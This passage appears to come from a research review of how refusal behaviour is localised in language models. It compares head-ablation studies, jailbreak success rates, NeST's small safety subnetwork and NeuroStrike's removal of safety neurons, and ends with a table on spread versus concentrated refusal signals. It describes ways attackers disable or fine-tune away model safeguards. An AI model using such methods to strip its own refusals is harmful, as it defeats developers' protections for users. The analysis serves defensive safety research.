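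To see which heads refusal depended on before and after this training, they scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-scoring heads for each prompt. The ranking was fairly stable across prompts in Llama 2 7B, where a few heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts. But the score ignores the sign of the output, so a head that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it. The highest-scoring heads were in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mainly in early layers.

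After training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers repeated the search and switched off more heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks. One attack that had succeeded on every prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters now succeeded on 0 to 4%. The highest success rate after training was 21%, for a different attack on Qwen2. Scores on seven general tests fell by at most 2.5 points, and refusal rates for harmless requests changed by no more than 2.5 points.

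Huang and colleagues compare the trained models only with the originals, not with a model trained on the same refusals with every head active, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from switching heads off. In the Gemma controls for *Addition by Subtraction*, preference training alone produced a substantial part of the gain.

### A small target or a spread one

None of the five studies reports fine-tuning or quantizing a model again after strengthening or repairing its refusals. Simple arithmetic suggests that spreading should help with some changes and not others. Suppose a model's signal for refusing totals 10:

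| Change | One component supplies 10 | A hundred supply 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | 0 left | 9.9 left |
| Add independent errors of about 20% to each contribution | total off by about 2 | total off by about 0.2 |
| Cut every contribution by 20% | 8 left | 8 left |

Independent errors partly cancel, so a hundred errors of 0.02 add up to about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. Rounding errors may behave somewhat like this, although their effects need not be independent. Fine-tuning that rewards compliance is closer to the last row, because it can push every contribution in the same direction, and then spreading gives no advantage.

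A small subnetwork is easier to maintain because a developer can record the output of a few neurons after each update and retrain them with little compute. NeST, for example, retrains 0.4 million weights. But an attacker who has the weights can find those neurons too. NeuroStrike, by some of the same researchers as NeST, finds neurons with similar probes and removes them. NeST is meant for hosted models, whose users can only send prompts.

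For open-weight models, spreading safety makes more sense, since it removes the easiest targets. It doesn't stop an attacker from fine-tuning the model to comply, a threat that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude. Freezing a small subnetwork doesn't stop this either, as the experiments on Llama 2 showed. To learn whether spread refusals survive fine-tuning better, researchers would need to compare models that refuse equally firmly at the start. Otherwise, a model could keep refusing only because it refused more firmly before fine-tuning.
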